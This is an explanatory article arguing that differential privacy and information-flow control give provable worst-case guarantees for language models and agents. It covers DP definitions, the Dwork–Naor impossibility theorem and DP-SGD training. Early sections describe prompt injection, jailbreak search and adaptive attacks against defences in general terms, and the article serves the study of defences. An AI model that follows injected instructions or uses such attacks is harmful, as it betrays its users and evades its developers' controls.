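# Differential privacy and information-flow control as worst-case guarantees for large AI models

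## Worst-case guarantees and the claim that AI cannot have them

A worst-case guarantee is a statement about a system that has been proved for every input and every attacker within a stated model, rather than measured on typical inputs. The stated model is the set of assumptions about which parts of the system work as designed and what an attacker can see and change. Ordinary software already has such guarantees. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) surveys many of them, including a machine-checked proof that the operating-system kernel seL4 lets information pass between separate parts of a system only through permitted channels.

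Researchers disagree about whether large AI models can have guarantees of the same strength. Several have argued that they cannot, because nobody can foresee all the free text these models accept and produce. Yet two techniques older than today's language models already give provable guarantees of this kind for systems built on them. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one training record can change what a model does. Information-flow control (IFC) limits which data can affect which outputs and actions. Both restrict the influence of an input without requiring anyone to judge what an output means. Researchers do not yet know how many other safety properties could take the same form.

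### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a function that takes a string of text, cut into units called tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it predicts a large body of text well. The parameters then stay fixed, so the training data, together with the design and the randomness of the training procedure, determine the probabilities it returns. To write a reply, a program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Plain sampling leaves every token with some probability above zero, so almost any string is a possible output, though often a very unlikely one. "Open-ended" here means that the model can take any text as input and produce any text as output.

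A prompt is the text that someone sends to the model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a conversation as alternating prompts and responses, where each response is drawn from the model's distribution given everything earlier in the conversation. An agent is a program that runs this exchange in a loop. Some responses encode a call to a tool, such as a web search or a payment system. The program carries out the call, puts the result into the next prompt and continues until a response goes back to the user.

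An agent's model reads the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any web page or e-mail a tool fetches as one stream of tokens. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *Composable Trust for Language Models* that nothing in the architecture separates instructions from data. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting text in data so that the agent follows it as an instruction.

### Average-case estimates and worst-case guarantees

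Suppose that a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and that one in a million prompts drawn at random from some source produces a forbidden reply. A tester who draws a thousand prompts has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. A service that receives a billion such prompts a day will produce about a thousand forbidden replies a day. Both estimates hold as long as the prompts keep coming from the same source.

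An attacker chooses prompts deliberately and needs only one that makes the model fail. Anyone who has that prompt can then use it with a failure rate of 100%. Bad prompts may also be numerous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens, so if the source draws evenly from those strings, a failure rate of one in a million still leaves about 10⁸⁸ bad prompts for the attacker to find. The one-in-a-million rate is specific to a model and a source of prompts, so it no longer applies when the source changes.

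Better estimates of rare failures do not remove this difficulty. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a chosen token would be the top prediction of three small models on eight precisely specified input distributions. They established the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, with 2³² random samples (about four billion). They then allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ model calls, too few for plain sampling to catch the event. The best methods were forms of importance sampling, which draws inputs from a shifted distribution where the rare output is common and then corrects for the shift. One of them adapts an existing algorithm for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions), so the search used to measure the rare failure is close to the search an attacker would run to cause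 it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked at a scale nearer to real use. For each test query, they measured the probability that a sampled reply shows unwanted behaviour, then used the largest probabilities in a small test to predict the largest in a big deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also show that a small probability becomes a large one over many attempts. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a prompt that works one time in a thousand has a 63% chance of working at least once in a thousand tries. Such forecasts are useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But the attackers in the misuse experiments did not adapt their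 queries to the model, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may.

Attacks can succeed much more often when they are adapted to the defence. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate on one model, averaged over several defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attack texts to 41.8% with attacks optimised against each defence. The optimised attacks were run on a subset of forty vulnerable cases.

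A single system can have both a proved guarantee and a measured success rate, as Shkolnikov's design does. It places an unmodified language model inside a fixed program that uses only trusted inputs to select the task and permit outside actions. Shkolnikov proves that no untrusted text can change the task or authorise an action, whatever the text contains and however the model reacts to it. The proof assumes that nobody has compromised the program, the party that labels the inputs or the interface that carries out actions. It does not cover whether injected text can spoil the model's written answer, which Shkolnikov could only measure. On held-out tests, the design raised the share of attacks withstood from 27% to 94%, and the share was 87% against attackers who adapted to the design. A cleverer attacker might lower that share further, but the proved guarantee would still hold unless one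 of its assumptions failed.

### The blanket claim

The strongest form of the claim against guarantees for AI is that nobody can prove any statement about an open-ended model that holds for every input and every attacker. The published arguments are narrower, though some are still very broad. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, presents a theorem on the limits of guardrails, the rules and filters meant to block unwanted prompts or replies, and applies it to all present and future AI architectures. His employer, the US standards institute NIST, publicised the proof in June 2026 as showing that no finite set of guardrails withstands all adversarial prompts. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a general AI infallibly, completely and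 tractably, and that only systems that are no longer general can have lasting certificates.

People who build defences have reached similar conclusions through practical work. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's internal states away from regions associated with unsafe text, but expressly disclaims a worst-case guarantee. Safety data are finite while the range of possible texts is enormous, and an internal state that looks safe can still lead to an unsafe sentence.

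Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) write in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that no general assurance of a perfect guardrail is possible, but that a guard can enforce particular policies exactly. The blanket claim that AI cannot have worst-case guarantees lacks this qualification. A single proved guarantee for one open-ended model would therefore refute it, though the narrower theorems could all still hold.

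Taken literally, the strong form of the claim is false. A program that cuts off every reply after a thousand tokens guarantees short replies against all attackers, and a system that refuses every request guarantees much more. An interesting counterexample has to protect something people care about and leave the model useful. The two serious candidates are differential privacy and information-flow control.

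Differentially private training limits each record's contribution and adds random noise, so that no single record has much effect on the probability of anything the finished model does. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model trained this way from the start. Its response to any query is statistically similar to that of a model that never saw a given sequence of 1,024 training tokens.

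With information-flow control, a program around the model labels each piece of data by source and secrecy and blocks any flow that the labels forbid. Garby and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that covers every agent written in their programming language, including agents that generate and run code. One version of the theorem holds even when the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

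### Influence, meaning and comparisons between runs

Differential privacy and information-flow control both guarantee an *influence property*, which limits how much a named input can change the distribution of outputs. The named input is a training record in differential privacy, and a piece of secret or untrusted data, such as a password or a web page, in information-flow control. A *meaning property* depends on what an output says or causes, such as whether it is true or would help someone do harm. Much of what the public wants from AI safety is a meaning property, and the impossibility arguments are strongest for these properties. Amer and colleagues conclude that a guard that only inspects outputs cannot exactly enforce a ban defined by their meaning or effect.

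In the theory of computation, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, a "semantic" property is any property of a program's input–output behaviour. Influence properties are therefore semantic in this sense. The term "meaning property" is narrower and applies only where someone must interpret an output or trace its effects in the world.

Most rules can be checked one run at a time, but checking an influence property requires comparing runs. For example, if a program reads a password and prints one word, a checker can tell from any single run whether it broke the rule against printing the word X. A checker cannot tell from a single run whether the printed word depends on the password. If the program prints "blue" for the password "rose", it might always print "blue", or it might print "blue" for passwords beginning with r and "green" for all others. A second run with the password "tulip" distinguishes the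 two programs, because the leaking one prints "green". The leak is the difference between the two outputs, either of which would be acceptable alone.

A *relational property* is one that a checker tests by comparing two runs of a system. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory. It represents a run as a trace, which is a sequence of states, and a system as the set T of all its traces. An ordinary trace property is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it when every one of its traces is acceptable, written T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set **H** of acceptable systems, and a system satisfies it when T ∈ **H**, so whether it holds depends on all the runs taken together. Hyperproperties include relational properties, but also properties that cannot be checked by comparing two runs, such as a limit on the mean response time over all runs. Every information-flow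 policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined is a hyperproperty and not a trace property. One of these is noninterference, the rule that changing secret or untrusted inputs does not change what a given observer sees.

The distinction matters to anyone who relies on filters, because removing some of a program's possible behaviours can never make it violate "never prints the word X", but can make its possible outputs depend on a secret. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing determining which. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If the system is restricted so that it always outputs the secret bit, every remaining run was possible before, but the output now always reveals the secret. Similarly, if a filter suppresses certain replies only when the password begins with r, a missing reply is evidence that it does.

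Language models involve chance, so comparing single outputs is not enough. A toy program that ignores the password and tosses a coin between "blue" and "green" will often print different words on two runs, although it leaks nothing. The comparison has to be between probabilities. The password has no influence if "blue" has probability 50% under every password, but it has some measurable influence if the probability is 50% under one password and 55% under another. Differential privacy limits a quantity of this sort, and *HyperPCTL* (2018), which presents a logic for probabilistic hyperproperties, expresses differential privacy as a formula about two databases that differ in one element. Comparing two cases can expose a violation, but a guarantee has to cover every such pair, so it must be proved from how the program works rather than by running it.

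Relational properties and meaning properties are not opposites. A requirement can call for two runs and for a judgement of meaning as well, as the last row here does:

| Requirement | Runs examined together | Must someone interpret the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Never prints the word X | One | No |
| Never writes to the network after reading a file | One | No |
| Never gives a false answer | One | Yes |
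| Printout does not depend on the password | Two | No |
| Two phrasings of a question get equally accurate answers | Two | Yes |

The network rule is Clarkson and Schneider's example of a trace property, and it applies readily to agents. A monitor can enforce it by watching the sequence of actions and stopping the agent at the first forbidden write, without reading what the agent wrote. But the rule is crude, because an agent that has opened any file can no longer send even a harmless e-mail. An influence property would permit that e-mail, provided that neither its content nor the decision to send it depended on the file. However, somebody would then have to track or prove which of the agent's outputs depend on which inputs.

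## Differential privacy: what it promises and the impossibility theorem behind it

Differential privacy came out of research on publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. This early goal was more ambitious than anything differential privacy promises. *How does differential privacy limit disclosure risk* (2024) quotes his definition of disclosure, which takes place whenever published statistics make it possible to determine somebody's record more accurately than before.

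### Why no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that this goal is impossible for any database that releases useful information. The obstacle is auxiliary information, meaning whatever an attacker knows from other sources. Suppose that people's exact heights are secret and that a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, and the published average alone reveals nothing about Gross, but together they give her exact height. The attack works even if Gross is not in the database, so removing her data would not protect her.

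Withholding the average for Lithuanian women is not a general remedy for such accidents, because Dwork and Naor show how to construct damaging auxiliary information for any useful publication. They write the useful answers as a string of bits that readers can learn from the publication but could not have guessed beforehand. Somebody who knows the data distils these answers into a shorter string r, which looks random to anyone who has not seen the answers, and then compares r with the secret one bit at a time, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If the secret is 1011 and r is 0110, the result is 1101.

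The string 1101 is the auxiliary information. It is harmless on its own because every possible secret would match it for some value of r, and all values of r are about equally likely. But a reader of the publication can compute r, reverse the combination and recover 1011. This method is the one-time pad, with the published statistics serving as the key.

Adding noise to the answers does not defeat the construction. The person preparing the auxiliary information cannot know exactly which noisy answers the attacker will see, so Dwork and Naor use an error-correcting code that lets the attacker recover the same r from any answers close enough to the true ones. Their proof assumes that the answers contain enough unpredictable information to hide the secret, and that the publication is safe against attackers who have no auxiliary information. Under these conditions, an attacker with both the answers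 and the auxiliary information almost always succeeds, while one with only the auxiliary information does hardly better than guessing.

Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is arguably contrived. Their theorem shows that a useful publication cannot come with a guarantee against every possible piece of auxiliary information, not that ordinary publications usually expose people. A useless publication, such as a blank page or a page of random digits, would meet Dalenius's goal. Encryption can achieve something close to that goal because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. Dwork points out in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that with a public database, the intended reader and the attacker are the same person, so no key can separate them.

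### The relative promise

Gross loses her secret whether or not her own record is in the database, so no way of handling that record could have protected her. Dwork and the computer scientist Frank McSherry therefore replaced Dalenius's absolute goal, which limited what anyone could learn, with a relative one. The publisher now promises that every output is almost as likely with a person's record in the data as without it. A harmful disclosure can still happen, but the person's decision to take part makes almost no difference to its probability.

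The change also reduces what a proof has to cover. Whether Gross's record changes the probability of an output is an influence property that depends only on the algorithm, so a mathematician can prove it without considering what the output means or what else its readers know. A proof about whether the output discloses something about her would have to account for both.

The definition compares two datasets D and D′ that are *neighbours*, which means that one contains exactly one record more than the other. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

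Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

- Pr is a probability over the random choices that M makes. The data are fixed, and the definition makes no assumption about where they came from.
- S can be any set of outputs, such as "the published count is above 500" or "the model's reply contains this phone number". Considering every S covers every event that an output could trigger.
- ε (epsilon) limits the ratio of the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1 the larger can exceed the smaller by about 10.5%, and at ε = 2 it can be about 7.4 times as large.
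- δ (delta) is a small allowance on top of that ratio. With δ = 0 the guarantee is known as pure differential privacy.

The inequality must also hold with the two datasets swapped, so it limits decreases in probability as well as increases. Some definitions of neighbours replace one record instead of adding or removing one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an algorithm with a given ε under the add-or-remove definition may have up to twice that value under the replacement definition. What counts as a record, the unit of privacy, matters even more. A record may be a person, a household or, as in VaultGemma, a stretch of training text.

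If the allowance δ is too large, a program can satisfy differential privacy and still expose someone's full record. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, describe a program that picks one person at random and publishes that person's record in full. With a million people in the data, changing any one record affects the output with a probability of only one in a million. The program therefore satisfies the definition at ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶, when neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, even though it exposes someone every time it runs. They conclude that δ should be smaller than about ε²/n, where n is the number of records. For a million records and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁻⁸.

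A post on the blog *Ted is writing things* calls the common description of δ as the probability that something goes wrong a sometimes inaccurate shortcut. The same ε and δ can describe two different cases. In the record-publishing program, δ is each person's chance of complete exposure. With noise drawn from a bell curve, unusual outputs push the ratio somewhat above e^ε without identifying anyone for certain.

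### A survey with coin flips

Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, is a simple way to meet the definition. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, another post on the same blog, illustrates it with a survey on illegal drugs. Each participant tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the participant tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

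A drug user says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a non-user says "yes" with probability 1/4. These probabilities are reversed for "no", so every answer is true with probability 3/4, and neither answer is more than three times as likely from one group as from the other. The record here is one person's true answer, and neighbouring datasets differ in that answer. The survey therefore satisfies the definition with e^ε = 3, or ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and δ = 0.

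A single "yes" no longer proves that the person who gave it uses drugs, but the researcher can still estimate how common drug use is. If a fraction p of participants use drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. With 400 "yes" answers out of 1,000, the estimate is p = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 30%.

The protection makes the estimate less accurate. Its standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points if 1,000 people had simply told the truth. To get the same precision with coin flips, the researcher would need to question about four and a half times as many people.

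Much less noise is enough when a trusted organisation holds the true answers and adds the noise once, to the total. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1. The organisation can publish the count plus a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose probability density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from zero. Changing the true count by 1 then changes the density at any published value by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, whether the database holds a thousand records or a hundred million.

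*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes an attack that this noise weakens. An attacker who knows that Mr X is in a medical database asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Both questions concern large groups, but the difference between two exact answers reveals whether Mr X has the trait. With suitable noise in both answers, the difference is no longer reliable evidence about him.

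### What an attacker can conclude

The ratio in the definition limits what an attacker can conclude about one record. Suppose an attacker knows every record except the target's and wants to find out whether the target is in the data. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* presents Bayes' rule as multiplying the attacker's prior odds by a likelihood ratio to give the posterior odds. This likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed output with the target's record divided by its probability without it. Under pure differential privacy, it cannot exceed e^ε.

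At ε = 2, an attacker who starts with even odds can reach odds of at most e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. That is a probability of e²/(1 + e²), about 88%. The ceiling is lower for an attacker who starts with a weaker suspicion, and it rises quickly with ε:

| ε | Largest ratio e^ε | Highest certainty from a prior of 10% | Highest certainty from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.9% | 52.5% |
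| 1 | 2.7 | 23.2% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 99.995% |

These figures ignore δ and are upper bounds, so a real attack may fall well short of them. But a proof with ε = 10 gives almost no protection by itself, even though it is a valid worst-case guarantee. Judging a claim that a system is differentially private requires knowing ε, δ and the unit of privacy.

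The same limit can be stated without prior odds. An attacker deciding whether the target's record was used is running a statistical test. The test's false-positive rate, α, is how often it labels an unused record as used, and its detection rate is how often it correctly labels a used one. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, no test can have a detection rate above e^ε·α + δ, or above 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α) (De Fondeville, 2026, *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*).

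At ε = 2 with a negligible δ, a test that wrongly accuses 1% of people absent from the dataset can detect at most 7.4% of those present. If the attacker tolerates more false accusations, the best possible balance is 88% detection with 12% false accusations. These limits apply to every test, including ones nobody has invented yet. Dwork and Roth note that almost all the algorithms in their book keep their guarantee against attackers with unlimited computing power.

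Average success rates can be misleading here, as they were for rare model failures. De Fondeville warns that a program that occasionally publishes a real record can look nearly harmless on the curve that plots detection against false positives. An attacker learns nothing about almost everyone in the data but everything about the one person whose record appears.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith remove the assumption that the attacker knows all the other records, and allow the attacker any prior beliefs about the whole dataset. They then compare what the attacker would conclude from the same output if the algorithm had run on the real dataset and if it had run with a default value in place of one person's record. Their proof implies that, under pure differential privacy, the probability the attacker assigns to any possible dataset differs between the two cases by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The attacker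 may still learn a great deal from the output, but would learn nearly the same if the default value had replaced that person's record.

When δ is above zero, this reading no longer covers every attacker. Their theorem then applies with high probability, assuming the data follow the distribution the attacker believes in. They describe an attacker who is certain that only one particular person in a database could have some trait, and gives even odds that this person does, when in fact everyone has it. A noisy count near the total convinces the attacker, almost beyond doubt, that the suspected person has the trait. If that person's record had been left out, the attacker would have had no reason, under the same beliefs, to change the even odds. The algorithm still satisfies the inequality in the definition, but the plain-English reading fails for an attacker whose beliefs rule out the truth.

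### Post-processing, composition and group privacy

Differential privacy would be of little use for language models if it had to anticipate each question that users might ask. Its *post-processing* property removes that need. Let M be (ε, δ)-differentially private and let f be any function applied to its output. For a set S of final results, let T be the set of outputs that f turns into members of S. Then

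Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

So f(M(D)) has the same guarantee as M(D). If f is randomized, the argument holds for each outcome of its random choices and therefore on average.

In model training, M is the training procedure and its output is the complete set of model parameters. A conversation with the trained model is a function f of those parameters and of randomness independent of the training data. The function can include a billion prompts, each chosen after reading the previous replies, or direct inspection of the parameters, along with any outside knowledge the attacker has. A successful jailbreak is also such a function, so the bound holds even if the model's safety training fails. An adversary can't exceed the original bound by searching for the worst prompt, the strategy that invalidated the average-case estimates.

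The argument requires that f have no further access to the private data. If an agent can also look up the training documents in a search index, its replies depend on those documents in a second way that the proof does not cover. The same applies if the developer trains a second model on those documents.

*Composition* bounds the total privacy loss when algorithms reuse the same data. If two algorithms with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ run on the same records with separate randomness, the probability of a particular pair of outputs is the product of their individual probabilities. Changing one record can alter the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so the product changes by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The δ values also add up. The rule still holds when an analyst chooses the second algorithm after seeing the first result. Ten statistics released at ε =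 0.1 each therefore have a total ε of at most 1, and developers can track the total across the thousands of steps in a training run.

Removing names from records offers no rule comparable to composition, and data that looks safe alone can identify people when combined with a second source. Dwork and Roth recall that someone identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymised" hospital data with the public voter list. Others identified Netflix subscribers by comparing their viewing histories with reviews on a film website. Even with composition, privacy loss still adds up over repeated releases. Dwork and Roth stress that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy under any method, so differential privacy is not alone in needing a limit on total use.

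*Group privacy* extends the guarantee from one record to several. To get from one dataset to another that differs in k records, change one record at a time and apply the definition at each step. The ratios multiply, so ε becomes kε. The allowance grows faster, because each later step multiplies the δ from earlier ones by e^ε:

δ_k = δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a single record has a meaningful guarantee. For ten records together, ε is 20, which allows the probability of an output with and without those records to differ by a factor of nearly half a billion, and δ is about 0.8%. At thirteen records, the bound on δ exceeds 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing. A strong guarantee for each record therefore does little to protect someone whose private details appear in a dozen of them.

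The guarantee is meant to weaken somewhat as group size grows. Dwork and Naor point out that a statistical database exists to reveal aggregate information about large groups. If the guarantee stayed at ε for groups of every size, replacing the entire dataset would hardly change the output, so the output would be worthless.

### The smoker and the study

In a parable by Dwork (2011), a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who reads it raises the premiums of a smoker named Mary. The study has harmed her, and the insurer now knows more about her health. This is a disclosure by Dalenius's standard but not under differential privacy, because the insurer would have raised her premiums whether or not she took part in the study.

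The definition limits how much Mary's decision to join can change the result. Suppose that a differentially private analysis with ε = 0.1 would report the link between smoking and cancer with probability 95% if Mary stayed out. The probability of not reporting it is then 5%. If she joins, that probability must stay between 4.5% and 5.5%, so the study will still report the link with a probability between 94.5% and 95.5%. Mary therefore cannot protect herself by staying out, and she takes on almost no extra risk by joining. Dwork adds that the finding may also help Mary, who enters a programme to stop smoking.

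*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that a measure comparing the insurer's beliefs before and after the study would count the whole discovery as a privacy violation. The alternative is to compare what the insurer would conclude if the study included Mary's record with what it would conclude if the study left her record out. That comparison separates what the study reveals about smokers in general from what it reveals because Mary was in it.

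The distinction became a public dispute over the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy. Kenny and colleagues used demonstration data from the new system to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were as accurate as those based on the 2010 data, and the researchers concluded that the system might not protect privacy universally. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that this was a mistake. The predictor had learned how names and places relate to ethnicity across the population, just as a study can show how smoking relates to cancer, and its predictions did not depend on any individual respondent's answer.

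Bun and colleagues are right about what the system promised. A voter can still reasonably object to strangers guessing her ethnicity, but differential privacy was never a remedy for that. Dwork and Naor's theorem shows why no complete remedy exists as long as the census remains useful.

### Records that depend on one another

A more technical objection is that differential privacy implicitly assumes that people's records are unrelated. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that no method can provide both privacy and useful results without some assumption about how the data arose. One person's participation may also leave traces in other people's records. In a social network, for example, someone may introduce two friends, whose link remains after that person's own entry is removed.

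Suppose an attacker knows that either all ten members of a family caught flu or none did, and considers the two equally likely. A hospital publishes a count of flu cases with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. If the attacker were instead 50% certain that a single unrelated patient had flu, the count could raise that certainty to at most 62%. But the family's two possibilities differ by ten cases, so the likelihood ratio can reach e⁵ and the attacker's certainty 99.3%. If one daughter withdraws her record, the attacker can still become up to 98.9% certain that she had flu, because the other nine records remain in the count.

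Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal report such an attack on real data in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. They used the social ties between users of Gowalla, a location-sharing service, to infer users' sensitive locations from differentially private answers. They argue that differential privacy assumes independent records and adds too little noise when records are correlated.

McSherry answered in the comments under their post that differential privacy makes no such assumption. The definition compares all neighbouring datasets and assigns no probabilities to the data, so correlations cannot invalidate it. Differential privacy hides the data that come from a person. Liu and colleagues wanted a stronger promise, which would hide facts about that person even when other people's data reveal them. Mittal replied that in many real datasets, other people's data do reveal such facts.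 For example, removing someone's genome from a database may not keep it secret if a close relative's genome stays in. McSherry agreed, but questioned whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution for that reason.

McSherry is correct about the mathematics. In the flu example, the daughter's own record changes the probability of any published count by a factor of at most e^0.5, as the definition requires. But the objection exposes a limit on the certainty ceilings in the table. They hold for an attacker who already knows every other record, because that attacker can learn only about the target from the output. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* extends them to attackers who know less. The flu example shows that this extension fails when the other records are evidence about the target. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) identifies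 assuming an attacker who knows every other record as one of three ways researchers have separated the effect of one record from knowledge about the population.

Stronger definitions for correlated data exist, but they bring back assumptions that differential privacy avoids. One of them, Pufferfish, lets the designer specify which facts to hide and how the data might have arisen. In 2016, *Privacy-preserving Analysis of Correlated Data* named the lack of suitable algorithms as the main obstacle to using it. Liu and colleagues propose a version that adds noise according to how strongly the records depend on one another, but they acknowledge that the publisher must know exactly how strong that dependence is. If the publisher underestimates it, the stronger promise may fail.

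Group privacy is a cruder protection that requires only an upper limit on how many records are linked. If at most ten records come from any household, the hospital can treat the household as the unit of privacy and add ten times as much noise to its count. The attacker's certainty about the family's flu then cannot rise above 62%, whatever the pattern of infection within the household. The noise's standard deviation rises from 2.8 cases to about 28, which hardly matters for a national total but could hide a small local outbreak.

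## Training a language model with differential privacy: method, cost and gaps

One person changes a count by at most 1, so a publisher knows how much noise will hide that person. One extra page of training text could change every parameter of a language model, and nobody can usefully bound the change in advance. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, pointed out that noise large enough to cover the worst case would make the finished model useless. Their method, DP-SGD, instead limits the effect of each example and adds noise at every step of training.

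### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats one step many thousands of times. The program takes a batch of examples and computes the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that came next. It then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry shows how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The program then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

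DP-SGD changes how the program chooses the batch and computes the gradient. With N training examples, each step runs as follows:

1. The program puts each example in the batch independently with a small probability q, so that a batch holds qN examples on average.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for every example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
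4. It sums the clipped gradients and adds to each entry an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σC. It then divides the result by qN.
5. It updates the parameters with this noisy average, as ordinary training would with an exact one.

After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by a vector of length at most C. The noise multiplier σ determines how well the noise hides that change. Random sampling gives further protection because an attacker does not know which steps used a particular example. At q = 1%, 99 steps in 100 do not use it, on average.

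### Adding up the privacy loss

A training run may have 100,000 steps, and adding up their ε values would give a total too large to be useful. Abadi and colleagues found a much smaller bound by tracking the *privacy loss*. For a given output, this is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability with a particular training example to its probability without it. The loss varies with the noise and is sometimes negative, so high and low values partly cancel over many steps. Adding up the ε values ignores this cancellation because it treats the loss as high at every step.

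To see the effect in a simple case, suppose there is no random sampling, so every step uses the example, and the example always shifts the sum by the full distance C. The loss at one step then follows a bell curve with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. Over T steps, the total loss has mean T/(2σ²) and standard deviation √T/σ. With σ = 100 and T = 10,000, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the total loss exceeds 5 only about three times in a million. The whole run therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 5 and δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Adding up the steps' separate ε values, for the same total δ, would give an ε of about 660.

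Random sampling makes the distribution of losses more complicated. The *moments accountant* of Abadi and colleagues handles this by bounding, for each positive number λ, the logarithm of the average value of e^(λ × loss). These bounds, written α(λ), add up across steps, and the total gives a valid δ for any chosen ε:

δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε).

For 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier composition theorem gives 9.34. ε grows roughly in proportion to q√T instead of qT. Newer accountants, including the one Google used for VaultGemma, compute the privacy loss distribution numerically and give tighter bounds.

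### Why the model's size and design do not matter to the proof

The calculation uses q, σ, T and δ, but not the number of parameters or the network's architecture. At each step, a single example can shift the sum of gradients in only one direction. The added noise is equally strong in all directions, and at right angles to the shift, the noisy sum has the same distribution with or without the example. Those directions reveal nothing about the example, so adding parameters does not increase the privacy loss.

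The proof also does not depend on how the network turns text into gradients, because clipping limits the length of every gradient. *Adversary Instantiation (2021)* describes the rest of training as post-processing of gradients that are already private. The bound holds even if training fails to converge or the model behaves in ways nobody understands. The only requirement is that the network's design allows the program to compute each example's gradient from that example alone.

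The bound covers even an attacker who wrote all the other training examples, a case that Abadi and colleagues explicitly allow for.

A model's size does affect its usefulness, because the noise has a component for every parameter. For a model with d parameters, the length of the noise is about σC√d, where C is the most that one example can contribute. With a billion parameters and VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614, that is about 19,400 times C. A batch of 1,000 examples can contribute at most 1,000 times C, about one-nineteenth of the length of the noise. VaultGemma's batches average 518,000 examples, so the useful signal can exceed the noise.

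### Smaller models and larger batches

Language model developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs, to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived such laws for DP-SGD in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and with 18 levels of noise added in training. Every run used batches of 1,024 examples, and they predicted results for other batch sizes by assuming that the loss depends mainly on the ratio of noise to batch size.

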